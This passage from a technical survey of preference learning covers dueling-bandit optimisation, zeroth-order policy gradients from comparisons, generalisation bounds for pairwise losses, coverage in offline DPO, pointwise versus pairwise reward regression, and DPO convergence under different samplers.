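The algorithm therefore follows the gradient uphill on average without measuring it, but the signal is small compared with the noise. Suppose there are ten parameters, δ = 0.1, the gradient has length 1, and the link is logistic, with slope 1/4 at zero. A move straight uphill then wins only 52.5% of the time, and the average step has length 0.0025η, although each actual step has length η or 0.

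If the link is flat at zero, as when a judge is almost indifferent between nearby options, the gradient term vanishes. Saha, Koren and Mansour (2022), in *Dueling Convex Optimization with General Preferences*, study links that behave like x^p near zero, where p = 1 covers the logistic link. Their estimate still points along the gradient, but its length is proportional to the gradient's length raised to the power p, so it shrinks quickly near the optimum. Finding a point within ε of the minimum of a smooth convex loss takes on the order of ε^(−4p) comparisons. For ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, this is 10,000 comparisons when p = 1 and a trillion when p = 3. Tuning the algorithm requires only p and two constants, which describe how steep the link is near zero and how far from zero that steepness holds, rather than the whole link.

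### The regret bound and the search experiment

Yue and Joachims measure regret by how often the best parameters w* would beat the ones that the algorithm compares:

sum over rounds of [P(w* beats w_t) − ½] + [P(w* beats w′_t) − ½]

where w′_t is the perturbed point. They assume one fixed, strictly concave utility. Even so, the S-shaped link means that the probability of losing to the current point is not convex over the whole parameter set. It is convex among points at least as good as the current one, and the proof shows that this is nearly enough for the usual gradient-descent argument.

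If there are n parameters, the allowed set has radius R, and the win probability changes by at most L per unit of distance, the expected regret over T rounds is at most about 2√(26RnL) · T^(3/4) for large T. With R = 1, n = 10 and L = 1/4, this is about 16 · T^(3/4). Regret cannot exceed 1 per round, so the bound is uninformative until T reaches about 68,000.

The algorithm worked in simulations under conditions that the theory does not cover. Yue and Joachims simulated users on a web-search dataset with 367 features for each query-document pair. The simulated users preferred rankings with a higher NDCG@10, which measures the quality of the top ten results. NDCG@10 can jump when two documents swap places, so the utility was not even continuous.

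After ten million comparisons, the learned ranking function scored 0.596 on average. A ranking support vector machine, a standard supervised method that had relevance labels for individual documents, scored 0.612. The support vector machine did better on 490 of 1,000 queries and worse on 389. Pooling 100 queries before each update gave 0.595, so a search engine could update its ranking in batches with almost no loss of accuracy.

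### Turning duels into gradients

Lu, Jadav and colleagues (2026), in *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback*, let the hidden loss change every round, as when users' tastes shift. Their reduction, Duel-To-First-Order, turns each comparison into an estimated gradient and passes it to a first-order method, meaning any method that needs only gradients. One round works as follows:

1. The first-order method proposes a point w at least δ from the boundary of the allowed set.
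2. The learner draws a random direction u of length 1 and compares w + δu with w − δu. Let o be 1 if w + δu wins and −1 if w − δu wins.
3. The learner computes ĝ = −(n / (2κδ)) · o · u.
4. The first-order method updates w as if ĝ were the gradient.

κ measures how sensitive the judge is to small differences in loss. If the two losses differ by a small amount x, o averages about κx in favour of the point with the lower loss. For the logistic link, κ = 1/2.

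For small δ, the loss at w + δu exceeds the loss at w − δu by about 2δ(∇f · u), so the average of o for a given direction u is about −2κδ(∇f · u). Multiplying this average by −nu/(2κδ) gives n(∇f · u)u, which averages to the gradient ∇f over all directions u.

With one parameter, a loss of slope 1 and the logistic link, the numbers are:

| δ | Better point wins | Possible estimates | Average estimate |
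|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.5% | −100 or 100 | 1.000 |
| 0.1 | 55.0% | −10 or 10 | 0.997 |
| 0.5 | 73.1% | −2 or 2 | 0.924 |

A small radius makes the estimate nearly unbiased but very noisy, because the two points are hard to tell apart. Increasing the radius reduces the noise, but the link's curvature then makes the estimate too small on average.

Lu and colleagues bound this bias with an identity that converts an average over a sphere into an average over the ball inside it:

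n · E[h(u)u] = E[∇h(v)]

where u is uniform on the sphere, v is uniform in the ball and h is any function without sudden jumps in value. They take h(v) to be the expected judgment between w + δv and w − δv. The chain rule then shows that the average of ĝ is an average of true gradients near w, each multiplied by the link's slope at that loss difference divided by its slope at zero.

If the link were a straight line, this factor would always be 1. For other links, if the loss changes by at most G per unit of distance and the link's second derivative is at most M, the loss difference is at most 2Gδ. The factor then differs from 1 by at most 2MGδ/κ, and the bias is at most 2MG²δ/κ. For the logistic link with G = 1 and δ = 0.1, this bound is 0.077. The bias in the table is only 0.003 because the logistic link has no curvature at zero.

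The reduction combined with online gradient descent resembles Yue and Joachims' algorithm. Lu and colleagues use a step size of D/√t divided by the length of ĝ, where D is the diameter of the allowed set. The length of ĝ cancels, so the learner moves a distance D/√t towards the winner before any projection. The update does not depend on κ, which affects only the regret bound. Unlike Yue and Joachims' algorithm, this one moves in every round, because a loss for w + δu is a win for w − δu.

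### Choosing the radius

The learner's regret is the average loss of the two compared points minus the loss of the best fixed point, summed over rounds. It has two main parts. The regret of online gradient descent grows with √T times the length of the gradients, and here that length is proportional to 1/δ. The reduction also adds an error proportional to δ in every round, for three reasons: the estimate is biased, the learner pays for points away from w, and it must stay clear of the boundary. Ignoring constants, the total is

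√T/δ + δT

With T = 10,000, a radius δ of 0.01 gives 10,000 + 100, a radius of 0.5 gives 200 + 5,000, and a radius of 0.1 gives 1,000 + 1,000. The total is lowest when the two terms are equal, at δ = T^(−1/4), where each is T^(3/4).

With full gradients, the regret would be of order √T, which at T = 10,000 is 100, compared with 1,000 when only comparisons are observed. The gap widens as T grows. Halving the average regret takes four times as many rounds with gradients but 16 times as many with comparisons.

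The constants make the guarantee even weaker. With D = 2, G = 1, ten parameters and the logistic link, the best radius gives a bound of about 23 · T^(3/4), or 23,000 after 10,000 rounds. That is more than the 20,000 that the worst possible choices could lose. With full gradients, the bound for the same D and G was 200.

Some losses allow better rates. A loss is strongly convex if it curves upwards at least as fast as some parabola, and smooth if its gradient changes gradually. In the table, ℓ is 1 + log T and P is the total distance a moving comparison point travels. The last column omits constants.

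| Losses | Learner compared with | Order of the regret bound | At T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | Best fixed point | T^(3/4) | 1,000 |
| Convex | Moving point | T^(3/4) · √(1 + P/D) | 1,414 if P = D |
| Strongly convex | Best fixed point | T^(2/3) · ℓ^(1/3) | 1,007 |
| Smooth and convex | Best fixed point | T^(2/3) · ℓ^(1/3) | 1,007 |
| Smooth and strongly convex | Best fixed point | √(Tℓ) | 320 |

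Strong convexity helps because the base method can use the known curvature. Its regret then grows as log T/δ² instead of √T/δ, which allows a smaller radius δ. At T = 10,000, the logarithm still cancels the whole gain over T^(3/4).

Smoothness helps because the first-order errors at opposite points cancel, which leaves an error of order δ² per round. To use this cancellation near the boundary of the allowed set, the learner compares points on an ellipsoid that flattens as it approaches the boundary. If the losses are also strongly convex, the ellipsoid shrinks over time, and the total error over T rounds grows only as log T.

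### What counts as regret

Kumagai (2017), in *Regret Analysis for Continuous Dueling Bandit*, had already reached √(T log T) for one fixed cost function that is smooth and strongly convex. Lu and colleagues match this rate when the losses change, but the two papers measure different things:

| Work | Hidden function | What the bound limits | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and Joachims | One concave utility | How often the best point would win, above one half | T^(3/4) |
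| Kumagai | One smooth, strongly convex cost | How often the best point would win, above one half | √(T log T) |
| Saha and colleagues | One smooth convex loss | Excess loss of the final point | ε^(−4p) comparisons |
| Lu and colleagues | Convex losses that can change | Excess loss of the compared points | T^(3/4) |

Regret based on win probabilities hardly distinguishes a bad choice from a much worse one. Under the logistic link, an option whose utility is 5 below the best adds 0.493 to the regret, and one that is 50 below adds 0.500. With regret based on losses, the second option would add ten times as much as the first.

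Kumagai proves that cost regret and win-probability regret differ by at most a constant factor, which depends on the link's steepest and shallowest slopes. If costs differ by at most 2, the logistic link's slope lies between 0.105 and 0.25, so the cost regret is between 4 and 9.5 times the win-probability regret. If costs can differ by 10, the upper factor is about 22,000. Both regrets still grow at the same rate in T, but the guarantee on cost regret becomes very loose.

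Kumagai also shows that no algorithm can improve much on √T. Two noisy measurements of the cost are enough to simulate one noisy comparison, so an algorithm using T comparisons can't do better than the best one using 2T measurements. With noisy measurements, the excess cost of the final point is known to shrink no faster than 1/√T, even when the cost is smooth and strongly convex. For such costs, reducing noisy measurements to a single bit therefore makes little difference to the rate. For convex losses in general, a gap remains between this √T limit and the T^(3/4) that the algorithms above achieve.

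These results assume that the judge's errors follow the link function. In *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024) distort the judge's perception of utility by an amount that shrinks over time as t^(ρ−1), as when a user gradually learns what they like. They prove that the regret is at least of order √T or T^ρ, whichever is larger. With ρ = 3/4, the distortion falls to a tenth of its initial size after 10,000 rounds, but T^ρ is still 1,000. A modified version of Kumagai's algorithm achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors if ρ is known.

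Convexity is also a strong assumption. *Lipschitz Dueling Bandits over Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) replaces it with the weaker condition that nearby options have similar utility.

### Comparing policies through their trajectories

The same idea can train a policy by perturbing its parameters, running both versions, and asking a judge which did better. The hidden function is now the policy's value, or expected return. However, the judge sees single trajectories rather than expected returns, so a worse policy may win by luck. The regret bounds above also don't apply, because the value of a neural-network policy is not a concave function of its parameters.

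Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, handle luck by averaging over many trajectories. A zeroth-order method estimates gradients from function values alone, and theirs, called ZPG, estimates differences in value from judgments. Each update has five steps:

1. Perturb the policy's parameters θ to θ + δu, where u is a random direction of length 1.
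2. Generate K pairs of trajectories, with one from each policy.
3. Ask M judges about each pair and record the fraction p who prefer the perturbed policy's trajectory.
4. Convert each p into a difference in return by inverting the link. For the logistic link this is log(p/(1 − p)), with p kept away from 0 and 1.
5. Average the K differences, multiply by n/δ, and move θ along u by an amount proportional to the result.

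The link should be inverted separately for each pair because a policy with lower average value can still win most judgments. Suppose a steady policy always earns 3, while a risky one earns 10 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 4. A logistic judge prefers the steady policy's trajectory 57% of the time. Inverting the link for each pair gives the steady policy a lead of 3 in 60% of pairs and a deficit of 7 in the rest, which average to the true difference of −1. But when the deficit is 7, the steady policy wins only about one judgment in 1,100, so measuring that gap takes thousands of judgments on a single pair.

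ZPG needs no reward model, and unlike DPO it allows for randomness in the environment. It assumes that the link is known and increasing, that its inverse isn't too steep, and that the value changes smoothly with the parameters. With returns between 0 and H, the expected squared length of the gradient after T updates is at most of order

Hn/T + n²√(log M)/√M + Hn√n/√K

The three terms come from the limited number of updates, judges and trajectories. Making the squared length smaller than ε takes on the order of n⁸H³/ε⁵ judgments, up to a logarithmic factor, so doubling the number of parameters n multiplies the bound by 256.

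The policy is only guaranteed to approach a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, and this may not be the best policy. For example, a robot learning to walk may be at a stationary point when it has learned to stand still, if every small change to its policy makes it fall over. Zhang and Ying expect convergence to the best policy under further conditions on the value function, but acknowledge that these conditions often don't hold in practice.

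ZPG was tested on a 5 × 5 grid with random rewards, where each move had a 40% chance of going in the opposite direction. Its final policy earned 1.94 on average, compared with 1.80 for a reward model with PPO, 1.71 for an online version of DPO and −4.13 for ordinary DPO, each with a margin of error of 0.09. Ordinary DPO may have done poorly because its derivation fails when moves are random or because it stays close to a weak reference policy, and the test does not separate these causes. Each update used 1,000 pairs with 1,000 simulated judges per pair, for a total of one million judgments, which would be impossible to collect from people.

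### Sign-SZPO

Inverting the link requires knowing it. Offline methods can estimate an unknown link from the data, but *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2026) doesn't need it. The algorithm, called ZSPO in an earlier version of the work, estimates only whether the perturbed policy is better, not by how much.

Each update perturbs the policy in a random direction and generates K pairs of batches. Each pair has one batch of b trajectories from the current policy and one from the perturbed policy, and a judge decides which batch has the higher average return. If the perturbed policy wins the majority of the K votes, the parameters move in the direction of the perturbation. Otherwise they move the opposite way. Zhang and Ying point out that finding the sign of every component of the gradient would require perturbing the parameters one at a time, which would take many more comparisons than testing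 a single random direction.

The link can be any smooth, symmetric, increasing function with a positive slope at zero, and the value must again change smoothly with the parameters. Up to logarithms, the expected length of the gradient is then at most of order

√n · (√(H/T) + 1/(√σ′(0) · K^(1/4)) + √ε_b)

A judge who is more sensitive to small differences has a larger σ′(0), which reduces the second term. The last term reflects the distinguishability limit ε_b, the gap in value below which votes may favour the wrong policy. More updates or votes do not reduce this term.

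The steady and risky policies show why. When the judge compares single trajectories, the steady policy wins 57% of the votes, so collecting more votes only makes the wrong answer more certain. With batches of two, the risky policy wins 60%. Larger batches bring each average closer to the policy's true value, and ε_b shrinks at least as fast as H/√b. But the gradient bound depends on √ε_b, and halving √ε_b can take batches 16 times as large. Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may not be able to judge the average quality of so many trajectories.

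They tested the algorithm on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, with a program as the judge. Each update used a single pair of trajectories and a single judgment, and all methods started from a policy trained to imitate expert data. The judge followed either the logistic link, which three of the other methods assume, or a linear one. The evolution strategy keeps whichever policy the judge prefers. Average final returns over 50 runs were:

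| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model with PPO | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Evolution strategy | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |

ZPG did slightly better when its assumed link was right. With the linear link, ZPG's return fell by 388 on HalfCheetah and 248 on Hopper, while Sign-SZPO's fell by less than 50 on each. Zhang and Ying conclude that using only the sign makes the method robust to the wrong link.

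The experiment is weak evidence for that explanation. With one judgment per update, the recorded win rate is either 0 or 1, so ZPG as the 2024 paper defines it can produce only two estimates for a given direction, equal in size and opposite in sign. ZPG therefore moves in the same direction as Sign-SZPO, and the assumed link affects only the step size. Differences in step size could explain the results just as well as robustness does. A test with many judges per pair would better distinguish the two methods.

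The success with single trajectories also depends on the environments. Zhang and Ying note that both simulated robots move almost deterministically, so chance rarely affects the result of a comparison. The grid would have been a harder test, because moves there often go in an unintended direction.

Language models have far more parameters than these robots' policies, and comparison-based methods can need more updates as the number of parameters grows. To address this, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) estimates sparse gradients, in which most entries are zero. It also replaces the live judge with existing preference pairs, so new comparisons don't require new judgments. A slightly changed model beats the current one if it gives the preferred response a higher probability and the rejected response a lower one.

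## What a finite set of pairs guarantees on new data

A model can reach a low loss on its training pairs by memorising them. For example, a network can learn which of two summaries won without learning what makes a summary good. Statistical learning theory bounds the expected loss on new pairs, called the risk, in terms of the loss on the training pairs. Most of its results assume independent training examples, but pairs that share an output are not independent.

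### Many pairs from few outputs

A set of n outputs yields n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 outputs yield 4,950 pairs. At most 50 of these can be disjoint, meaning no output appears in two of them. A model's large error on one output can affect all 99 pairs that contain it.

Suppose that half of all possible outputs have a feature that the model misreads, and that the loss on a pair is the fraction of its two outputs with this feature. In a random sample of 100 outputs, each output appears in 99 of the 4,950 pairs, so the average loss over all pairs equals the fraction of the sample with the feature. This average estimates the risk with a standard error of 0.05. Splitting the sample into 50 disjoint pairs gives the same average, while 4,950 independent pairs would give a standard error of 0.005.

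Statisticians call an average over all pairs in a sample a U-statistic. Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis study the ranking rule that makes the fewest mistakes on all the pairs in *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*. For classes of rules of limited complexity, they prove that its risk exceeds that of the best rule in the class by at most an amount of order 1/√n, where n is the number of outputs rather than pairs. The same bound holds for a learner that uses only n/2 disjoint pairs.

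The additional pairs can still help. Suppose the loss is 1 when exactly one of the two outputs has the feature, and 0 otherwise. Knowing one output then gives no information about the loss on its pairs. The standard error is 0.007 with all 4,950 pairs, but 0.071 with 50 disjoint ones. Clémençon and colleagues split the error of the average into the contributions of single outputs and a remainder that depends on combinations of outputs, and show that the remainder is negligible. If the contributions of single outputs also vary little for rules close to optimal, the excess risk shrinks faster than 1/√n.

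### From an online learner to new pairs

Online-to-batch conversion turns a bound on online regret into a bound on risk. When each loss depends on a single example, the learner chooses its parameters before the next example arrives, so its loss on that example is an unbiased estimate of the risk. The errors of these estimates tend to cancel over many rounds.

A learner given pairs compares each new example with earlier ones it has already trained on. Suppose the quality of outputs is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a learner memorises the quality of every output it has seen and guesses 0.5 for any new one. It ranks a new output correctly against an old one 75% of the time, but ranks two new outputs correctly only 50% of the time. Its error rate during training is therefore about 25%, which understates its true risk of 50%.

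Using each example in only one pair would restore the usual proof. But Wang and colleagues point out that this wastes data, and that learners which keep some of the history do better in experiments. Their own bound allows the learner to compare each example with all earlier ones. It assumes that the examples are independent, that the loss lies between 0 and 1 and has a limited slope, and that a finite number of functions can approximate the whole class to any given accuracy. The probability that the learner's average risk exceeds its average online loss by more than ε is then at most

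(2N + 1) · exp(−(cn − 1)ε²/64 + ln n)

N is the number of functions needed to approximate every function in the class to within ε/16, for a loss with slope at most 1. The averages leave out the first fraction c of the rounds, when the learner has few earlier examples to compare with. If the loss is convex, the average of the learner's parameters has the same guarantee. Otherwise, one can test each round's parameters on the later examples and choose those with the lowest loss plus a penalty for small test sets.

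For scores that are weighted sums of d features, N grows exponentially with d, so the number of examples needed grows in proportion to d. Kar, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2013), in *On the Generalization Ability of Online Learning Algorithms for Pairwise Loss Functions*, remove this dependence for many classes. They first average over the new example, which leaves a sum over only the earlier examples. They then use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random coin tosses. For weight vectors of bounded length, this complexity falls as 1/√n regardless of d.

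Suppose that all margins lie between −1 and 1, the loss has slope at most 1, and we want the average risk to be within 0.1 of the average online loss with 95% confidence. If the averages leave out the first half of the rounds, Wang and colleagues' bound requires about 960,000 examples for ten features and 7.6 million for 100. Kar and colleagues' bound covers every round and requires about 22,000 examples in both cases.

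Their full result also compares the learner with the best function h* in the class. For a loss between 0 and B, with probability at least 1 − δ,

average risk ≤ risk of h* + R_n/(n − 1) + 4C + 6B · √(log(n/δ)/(n − 1))

where R_n is the online regret and C is the Rademacher complexity averaged over the rounds. Online gradient descent has regret of order √n, so the excess risk is of order 1/√n, up to a logarithmic factor.

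Excess risk falls faster when the loss is strongly convex. If the loss includes a penalty on the squared length of the weights, and the learner's regret grows only as log n, the excess risk falls roughly as 1/n rather than 1/√n. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the excess risk after 10,000 examples is 0.0001 instead of 0.01. This guarantee applies to the loss with the penalty included, so a strong penalty speeds up learning but may produce a function that ranks new pairs worse.

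### Keeping a buffer of past examples

With 10,000 examples, comparing each new one with all earlier ones takes about 50 million comparisons, so practical algorithms keep only a buffer of s past examples. Kar and colleagues extend their bound to buffers that choose examples by their position in the stream rather than their content, such as a buffer that always drops the oldest one.

With a buffer of s examples, the complexity and confidence terms of the bound shrink as 1/√s instead of 1/√n, where n is the number of examples seen in training. If the buffer holds 100 examples, these terms stay at around 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, however long training lasts. If the loss is strongly convex and regret is logarithmic, the excess risk is of order 1/s, up to logarithmic factors.

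A buffer can also introduce the kind of dependence that invalidated the original proof. Kar and colleagues found this error in an earlier analysis, which treated the average loss on a random buffer as equal to the average loss on all past examples. The two are equal for parameters fixed in advance, but the learner's parameters depended on the buffer because it had trained on those examples.

In round t, their own algorithm, OLP, replaces each buffered example with the new one independently with probability 1/t. The buffer therefore always holds s independent draws from the examples seen so far. They prove that, for a class of fixed complexity, OLP's average regret over all pairs is at most of order √(log n/s) + 1/√n. This bound vanishes only if the buffer size s grows faster than log n, and Wang and colleagues' results for finite buffers also require logarithmic growth.

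On 18 classification datasets, OLP performed about as well as the older algorithm with the faulty proof, and sometimes slightly better with small buffers. The older algorithm still has a valid risk bound, because Kar and colleagues' result for buffers applies to it.

### The last parameters instead of the average

The bounds above apply to an average over rounds, but practitioners usually keep the final model. Ying and Zhou (2015) prove in *Online Pairwise Learning Algorithms with Kernels* that the final model converges for an algorithm called OPERA. OPERA learns from examples with numerical labels, such as ratings, and predicts the difference between two labels. It can learn nonlinear functions of the inputs because it uses a kernel, which measures how similar one pair of inputs is to another.

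For each new example, OPERA takes a gradient step on the squared error of the predicted differences, averaged over all earlier examples. The step size in round t is proportional to t^(−θ), with θ between 1/2 and 1. Unlike the methods above, OPERA needs neither a limit on the size of the function nor a strongly convex loss. The proof is difficult because the earlier examples have already influenced the function, so the gradient is biased even conditional on those examples.

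If the examples are independent and the labels are bounded, the last function converges with probability 1 to the best approximation that the kernel allows. With a Gaussian kernel, the error goes to zero. When the kernel's function class contains the true function, the squared error after T examples is at most of order T^(−1/3), up to logarithmic factors.

This rate is slower than the rate of about T^(−1/2) that Ying and Zhou derive from Kar and colleagues' bound for the average of the functions. After a million examples, the slower rate gives 0.01 and the faster one gives 0.001, ignoring constants. But the faster rate requires a limit on the size of the function, and someone has to tune that limit to the data.

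### Examples that depend on one another

Successive segments of a robot's movement are dependent even before pairing. *Three Rates of Convergence or Separation via U-Statistics in a Dependent Framework* (Duchemin, De Castro and Lacour, 2021) extends Wang and colleagues' conversion to data from a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its current one.

The guarantees assume that the effect of the starting state fades at a uniform rate, which fails if a robot starts in one of two rooms and cannot move between them. They also assume that a single distribution, multiplied by a constant, bounds the probabilities of the next state from every current state. This rules out a robot that moves deterministically through a continuous space. Many simulated robots are nearly deterministic, so the constant would be very large for them.

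### Coverage

A low risk means that a model does well on new pairs from the same source as the training pairs. A policy trained offline, from a fixed dataset, also needs to do well on the outputs it produces itself. Coverage is the extent to which the data include the outputs a good policy would produce.

A simple measure of coverage is the largest ratio of an output's probability under the good policy to its probability in the data. A low ratio means good coverage. In the running example with β = 0.5, the optimal policy produces A 71.5% of the time. If A makes up 1% of the outputs in the data, the largest ratio is at least 71.5, and if A never appears, it is infinite.

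*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that the DPO loss is flat on outputs outside the data, so training gets no useful gradient there. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that its algorithm for trajectory preferences can perform about as well as any target policy that the data cover.

Poor coverage also increases the amount of data needed. In the analysis of *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026), the number of samples offline DPO needs to estimate the policy's parameters to within ε grows at least as fast as the coverage ratio divided by ε². In the worst case, this ratio grows exponentially with the size of the allowed parameters.

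The size of the error also depends on which outputs the judges compare with each other. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) treats the comparisons as a graph and finds that better connected graphs lead to smaller errors. Suppose judges compare ten outputs only in a chain, the first with the second, the second with the third, and so on. The estimated gap between the first and last outputs is the sum of nine estimated gaps. If the errors in those nine gaps are independent and equally large, the standard error of the sum is three times that of a single gap.

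### The benchmark policy and the curvature of the loss

*Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) bounds how far a policy trained offline can be from a benchmark policy that has the lowest possible expected loss on every pair separately. When judgments follow the Bradley-Terry model, DPO's benchmark is the optimal KL-penalised policy.

Suppose that the trained policy's expected loss is within ε of the benchmark's. The KL divergence of the benchmark from the trained policy, averaged over prompts, is then at most

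√(ε/c) + √(Cε/c) + ½ · e^R · Cε/c

R is an upper bound on the difference between two outputs' log-probability ratios, and c is the curvature of the loss around the benchmark. The coverage constant C limits how much larger the squared errors in log-probability can be on the benchmark's outputs than on the data. C is at most the coverage ratio defined above, and can be much smaller if the policy can generalise from similar outputs.

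The proof first uses the loss's curvature to show that a small excess loss implies small squared errors on the data. This step fails when the loss is nearly flat, because very different policies then have almost the same loss. The proof then uses coverage to show that the errors are also small on the benchmark's outputs, and finally converts them into a KL divergence.

The squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, while the logistic loss flattens as the margin grows. Agarwal and colleagues therefore expect the squared loss to work better, but their bound assumes that the policy class contains a benchmark policy, which may not hold for the squared loss. If judgments in the running example follow the Bradley-Terry model, the squared loss is lowest at margins of 0.322 for A over B, 0.165 for B over C and 0.462 for A over C. No policy can have all three margins, because the first two add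 up to 0.487 rather than 0.462. A second version of the bound requires the assumption to hold only approximately.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) uses an example with three outputs to show that DPO may not improve the policy when the policy class is too restricted to contain the benchmark, even with unlimited Bradley-Terry data and perfect optimisation. DPO can move the policy in the right direction, in the wrong one or not at all, depending on how often judges compare each pair, so coverage alone does not guarantee improvement.

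Agarwal and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model to summarise Reddit posts, using either the logistic or the squared loss, and had Gemini 1.0 Ultra compare the resulting summaries with the initial model's. Quality peaked after about 2,000 steps with both losses, then collapsed with the logistic loss but stayed high with the squared loss. Using a reference policy consistently helped with the squared loss.

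At the end of training, the difference in log-probability ratios averaged about 73 with the logistic loss and 5 with the squared loss. The logistic runs used β = 0.1, so 73 corresponds to a margin of 7.3, where the logistic loss has a curvature of 0.0007 with respect to the margin, compared with 2 for the squared loss. If R is 73, the factor ½ · e^R in the bound exceeds 10³¹, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for the logistic runs.

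The collapse fits the theory, but the bound is too loose to predict when it will happen. The experiment also included only three values of β, none above 1. On a similar task, Tang and colleagues found that several losses reached about the same quality at their best settings, so stopping the logistic runs early or using a larger β might have removed much of the difference.

### Pointwise or pairwise regression

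*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to train a reward model on numerical ratings. Value regression (VR) minimises the squared error of each predicted reward. Value difference regression (VDR) minimises the squared error of the predicted difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt.

They assume that the true reward is a learnable function plus an arbitrary term that depends only on the prompt. The term cancels when VDR subtracts one reward from another, but it can mislead VR. Suppose that a prompt-only term adds 5 to both rewards, and that the learner has to choose between two candidate functions:

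| | Good answer | Bad answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded reward | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Candidate 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Candidate 2 | 4 | 5 | −1 |

VR chooses candidate 2 because its squared errors add up to 4, compared with 50 for candidate 1, even though candidate 2 ranks the bad answer first. VDR chooses candidate 1, which predicts the difference exactly. Lee and colleagues prove that in some cases VR still chooses badly after many prompts, while VDR's probability of making any mistake falls exponentially with the number of prompts.

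Their bounds limit the squared error of the predicted rewards after subtracting each prompt's average. For a finite set of candidate functions, VR's bound contains three parts:

- an error caused by the prompt-only term, which does not shrink with more data
- an error that depends on the scale of the rewards and shrinks only with the number of prompts
- an error from noise in the ratings, which shrinks with the total number of responses

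VDR's bound has no error from the prompt-only term, and most of the error that depends on the reward scale now shrinks with the total number of responses. Suppose there are 1,000 prompts with 100 responses each, the candidate functions never exceed 1 in size, and rewards can reach 10 with a noise variance of 1. If we ignore constants and the number of candidates, VR's bound is 0.011 plus the error from the prompt-only term, and VDR's is 0.0011. About 0.001 of VDR's bound depends only on the number of prompts, so collecting more responses to the same prompts would hardly reduce the bound.

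For linear functions, neither method is always better. VDR's bound again has no error from the prompt-only term, but differences can be less informative than absolute rewards. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a common response has reward θ and a rare one has reward 2θ, where θ is unknown. VR can estimate θ from the common response alone, so it learns the difference between the two rewards without ever seeing the rare response. VDR learns only from pairs that contain one of each, which make up about 2% of pairs if the rare response appears 1% of the time.

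Lee and colleagues showed this trade-off in a simulation with 200 prompts and eight responses per prompt. Without a prompt-only term, VR chose better responses than VDR in all eight repetitions at every non-zero frequency they tested for the rarer kind of response. At a frequency of 2%, VDR overtook VR as the prompt-only term grew.

Lee and colleagues also compared the methods on text. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 1,000 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from seven datasets, and three existing reward models rated them. VR and VDR each trained a linear function of the Llama model's internal representation on 800 of the prompts, then chose responses to the other 200. With 64 or more rated responses per training prompt, VDR's choices came significantly closer to the best available reward than VR's did, for all three reward models. With 512, VDR's shortfall was 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%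 smaller than VR's. Lee and colleagues conclude that the better method depends on how many rated responses each prompt has.

VDR's advantage here required about 410,000 ratings (512 responses to each of 800 prompts), far more than people could provide. Although the 512 responses to a prompt form 130,816 pairs, averaging the squared error over all of them takes little computation, because it requires only the 512 individual errors with their mean subtracted. The theory covers only the squared loss on numerical differences, and Lee and colleagues leave open whether the same trade-off holds for the logistic loss on Bradley-Terry judgments.

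## How fast training on pairs converges, and to what

Even with unlimited comparisons that cover every output, a policy still has to reach the lowest loss by gradient descent. Shi and colleagues find that the number of steps this takes for DPO depends on the sampler, the rule that decides which pairs of outputs the judge compares.

### The error of a pair

They analyse a tabular policy, which has one adjustable number θ(y) for each output y, like the policy in the earlier example of a single gradient step. With a uniform reference policy, the score of y is βθ(y), apart from a constant that cancels in every margin. The error of a pair is the true reward difference minus the policy's margin:

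δ(y, y′) = r(y) − r(y′) − β(θ(y) − θ(y′))

When every error is zero, the policy maximises the KL-penalised reward. Training starts at the reference policy, where all margins are 0, so the error for A and C is initially their reward gap of 1.

The gradient depends on the error only through the difference between the true and the modelled probability that y wins:

Δ(y, y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)) − σ(β(θ(y) − θ(y′)))

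For A and C this starts at 0.731 − 0.5 = 0.231. Suppose the sampler draws both outputs uniformly. With the step size that Shi and colleagues use, one step raises each output's score by four times its average Δ over all outputs. The error of a pair therefore becomes

new δ(y, y′) = δ(y, y′) − 4 · (average of Δ(y, y″) − average of Δ(y′, y″))

where both averages run over all outputs y″. If the logistic function were a straight line with slope 1/4, Δ would equal δ/4 and a single step would remove every error. The slope is 1/4 only at zero, however. At a gap of 1 it is 0.197, so the correction for A and C is too small and part of the error survives.

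### Uniform and mixed samplers

Shi and colleagues prove that, with rewards between 0 and 1 and exact gradients, uniform sampling leaves an error of at most 0.588^T after T steps. This is linear convergence, meaning each step multiplies the error by at most a fixed factor. Their proof shows that margins never exceed 1.214, where the logistic function has a slope of about 0.1766, and that the factor is at most 2 − 8 × 0.1766 ≈ 0.587.

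A better sampler makes up for the flattening of the curve by choosing pairs with large reward gaps more often. The right frequency for a pair with gap x is proportional to

1/σ′(x) = 2 + exp(x) + exp(−x)

A mixture of two samplers achieves this. The first draws both outputs uniformly. The second draws one output with probability proportional to exp(r) and the other with probability proportional to exp(−r), so it tends to pair a good output with a bad one. Under the mixture, the judge compares A with C about 1.24 times as often as B with C.

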